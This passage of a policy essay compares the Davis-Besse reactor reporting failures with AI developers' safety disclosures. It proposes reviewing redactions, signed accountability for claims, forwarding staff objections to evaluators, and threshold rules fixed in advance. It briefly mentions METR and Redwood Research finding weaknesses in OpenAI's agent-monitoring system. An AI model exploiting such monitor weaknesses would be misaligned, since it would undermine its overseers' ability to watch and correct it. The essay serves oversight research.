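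The main drawback of fuller disclosure is the loss of confidentiality. Anthropic's concern that disclosure could speed up its competitors deserves some weight, because faster progress elsewhere could be dangerous. Under SB 53, a developer may redact trade secrets from the documents it has to publish, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the full version for five years. This preserves the evidence but gives outsiders no right to see it. A stronger rule would let a regulator or a second evaluator read all the redacted material and state publicly whether it supports the developer's conclusion.

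The company would still compile the index and could leave things out. An evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill may also hesitate to complain. As Bot Mutiny noted, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Sign only for what one has checked

The green sheets recorded that people had reviewed a letter, but not what they had checked. A better form would make each signer say which statements they were vouching for and how they knew they were true. Whoever did the work would sign for the result, so Goyal would have had to approve or correct the claim about 1996, and everyone else would have had to write that they were relying on him.

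Such a form would also make it harder to stay deliberately ignorant, since a manager would have to state in writing that he had not looked. Readers could apply the same distinction to public claims. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working system, but METR has not verified this.

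Requiring people to sign for statements in safety reports would take staff time and slow the reports down, and lawyers would probably advise people to sign for as little as possible. Signing can also become routine, as it had at Davis-Besse. Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company merged into its products. If AI agents also run the tests and summarise the results, there may be no human with first-hand knowledge to sign.

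### Send objections with the report

Goyal objected to inflated figures in August 2001, and his colleagues responded by changing the wording. The NRC received a letter that he had signed off on, with no sign of a dispute. A better rule would require the company to send the regulator or evaluator any unresolved objection from someone who worked on the evidence, along with the company's answer. Staff could also speak to the evaluator without a manager present, under confidentiality terms they knew in advance.

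SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks when they report dangers or violations to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who told one that a report was wrong might have no protection under that part of the law, even if the company had brought the evaluator in.

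The rule would give companies less control over their secrets, and evaluators would have to read some objections that turn out to be trivial or mistaken. Staff might also stop putting doubts in writing if they knew outsiders would read them.

A channel for objections would not have solved everything at Davis-Besse, because it is of little use to someone who would rather not press an objection. According to the facts FirstEnergy admitted, Goyal himself assured a colleague that the assumption about the 1996 inspection was correct. At the NRC, three people preferred a shutdown order but chose not to file a formal dissent.

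### Decide beforehand what happens at the deadline

The NRC chose 31 December 2001 as a date for inspections but left operators free to argue for a later one. FirstEnergy then obtained seven more weeks with an offer that contained nothing new about the condition of the nozzles. A firmer rule would state in advance what evidence a company needs to continue, and what it must do without that evidence. Only new evidence on the same question would justify an extension. The rule would also put the burden of proof on the company. In 2001, that would have spared the NRC's staff from trying to prove the existence of a leak they could not see.

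AI developers' own thresholds need the same treatment, including a rule for uncertain results. METR's main benchmark analysis put Anthropic's rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic was below a threshold of two if the threshold applies to the best estimate, but over it if the threshold applies whenever the interval includes two. (METR's baseline may also differ from the one in Anthropic's policy.) A company that has not chosen between these readings in advance can pick the more convenient one after seeing the result.

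The stricter reading would produce false alarms, some of which would delay harmless models at great expense. A fixed rule can also be badly designed, which is one reason regulators like to keep some discretion. And a developer that sets its own threshold can change it later.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The NRC had inspectors stationed at Davis-Besse and could order the plant to shut. METR's visit to Anthropic was large by comparison with most outside reviews. At 40 hours a week, it came to about

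2.5 people × 11 weeks × 40 hours = 1,100 hours,

or roughly three quarters of the 1,422 hours the NRC spent inspecting Davis-Besse in 1999. But METR was studying a single question, had no power to order anything, and finished on 29 October. More inspectors would not necessarily be enough, either. The NRC's were on site for years and did not recognise what the rust meant.

FirstEnergy wrote its letters because the NRC could close its plant. A US AI developer needs no comparable federal licence to train or run a model, so it has less to gain by deceiving a regulator and more reason to worry about customers, investors and whether it appears to be keeping its own promises. A reporting rule backed by the power to stop a release would give evaluators better information in some cases, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to slant what they report.

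A more serious difficulty is that claims about how much AI speeds up research can't be checked the way the nozzle count could. Each nozzle was either visible on the tape or not, so an inspector could later show that a count of 45 should have been 23. METR's benchmark estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions. Brinsa reported that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is a different measure from METR's. With such figures, a company can choose a favourable number without lying. Penalties for false statements will therefore be less effective for AI than they were for reactors, and rules about disclosing the underlying data and methods will matter more.

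Investigators reexamined the Davis-Besse letters after the hole in the reactor head was found. Many false statements about AI would leave no such evidence. If a report put the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 when it was really one in 100, there would still be a 99% chance that no catastrophe happened to expose the error. Break-ins are an exception because the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did.

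Nobody can go back and inspect the reactor head as it was in April 2000, but an AI developer that keeps its old models and test records could let an evaluator repeat a test years later. Storing the models would cost money, and the developer would have to guard them against theft for as long as it kept them. It would also have to let the evaluator run them. In its study of Anthropic, METR relied on records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.
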